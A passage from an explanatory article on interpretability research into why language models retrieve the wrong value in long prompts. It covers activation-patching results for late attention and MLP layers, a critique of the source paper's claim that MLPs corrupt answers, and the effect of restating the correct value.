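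The two measures are more useful for detecting errors. A classifier that combined them reached an AUROC of 0.83 for Llama 2, compared with 0.55 for attention alone and 0.63 for the match alone. But a measure that helps detect errors doesn't necessarily identify the component that caused them.

### The right value from the wrong distance

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* did intervene on the layers, using a simpler task. A prompt might set KEY1 to "apple", later set KEY2 to "banana", and then ask for KEY1. The paper calls a wrong answer a procedural hallucination, because the model fails to follow a rule given in the prompt. A model faces a similar problem when it reads a date or a name from a document, although a wrong answer in this task is not a false belief about the world.

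The hardest prompts contained long filler that repeated the wrong word, "banana", 12 times. With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5 3B answered 10.7% of the questions correctly, while Gemma 2 2B answered 99.5%. In 65% of its errors, Qwen output a wrong word from the set of about 50 possible values. In the rest, it output something else, such as punctuation. The earlier probing results showed that the right value was often still readable in the last layer when Qwen output a wrong one.

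To locate the failure, the researchers ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the filler. One had random filler and the other repeated the wrong word. They copied the output of one late attention or MLP layer from the first run into the second and calculated

restoration = (M_patched − M_failed) ÷ (M_successful − M_failed)

where M is the logit of the right word minus that of its competitor. A value of 1 would mean that the change fully restored the right word's lead, and a negative value means that it made matters worse.

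The largest positive effects came from attention. One late attention layer restored 18% of the lead in the instruction-tuned Qwen model, 23% in Llama 3.2 3B and 36% in Gemma. In the failed runs, late attention had evidently passed on less information favouring the right word, or more favouring the wrong one.

The paper concludes that late MLP layers corrupt the answer, because copying in their outputs from the successful run often lowered the right word's lead. In Qwen, the last MLP layer had a restoration of −20%. This is weak evidence that the MLPs cause the error. If that layer were the cause, replacing its output with the one from the successful run should have helped. Perhaps the last MLP tends to reduce the lead of whichever word is ahead, so its output from the successful run reduces the right word's lead. Several other late MLP layers also had small positive effects.

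Repeating the correct value closer to the question nearly eliminated the errors in some settings. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen answered none of 400 questions correctly, but it answered 399 correctly when the prompt restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. The model could do the task but failed to retrieve a distant value when other words competed with it.

The paper also describes two control conditions, one repeating irrelevant text in the same format and one repeating the wrong value, but reports no results for them. Without them, we can't easily tell how much of the gain came from the restated value and how much from the repeated format. The benefit also differed between models in a more natural task based on notes. At the same distance, restating the information raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 74% to 100%, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 43.5% to 58%.
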